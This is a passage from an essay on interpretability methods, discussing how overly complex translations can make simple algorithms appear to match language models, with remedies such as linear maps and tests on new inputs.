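If each input produces its own pattern of activity, the translation can identify the input from the pattern and run the algorithm itself. It can then set the network's activity to whatever produces the required answer. We would learn about the translation rather than the network, just as we learn little about a robot from a utility function made up to fit its moves.

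Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a complicated enough translation, a simple algorithm for this task matched language models almost perfectly even when their parameters were random. It also matched models with 31 million and 70 million parameters at the start of training, although these models never learn the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the algorithm fitted it well from the start.

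Researchers may not be able to find the translations that the theorem proves exist. One algorithm for comparing pairs matched the network only about half the time under every kind of translation Sutter and colleagues tried, probably because those translations were too simple.

One remedy is to allow only linear translations. In the largest language model, the match under a linear translation rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as we would expect if the test were measuring something real. But some small networks store information in ways that a linear translation can't capture. *Parasite Features* (2026) also reports that some linear translations connect causally unrelated features. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

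Researchers can also compare how well a translation fits the trained network with how well it fits an untrained one, or prefer simpler translations when they fit nearly as well. Sutter and colleagues think the right choice depends on the case and know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated translation.

A more promising remedy is to require that the account work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated translation on names they had not used to fit it, the match was poor. Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that passes the unrestricted test, because the translation would let us control the network's answers. But they argue that few of these algorithms explain anything. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the two-variable method, we can predict that the child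 will also succeed with arrows, but we can't make such a prediction from an algorithm that we have forced onto the network.

Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorems by Conant and Ashby and by Sutter both show that some correspondence exists between a system and a model, but not that the system itself works that way. The evidence for planning in Sokoban is much stronger because it includes a specific account of where the plans are in the network and how the network extends them. Taufeeque and colleagues also extended the network to levels much larger than any it had trained on, and its internal representations still worked.
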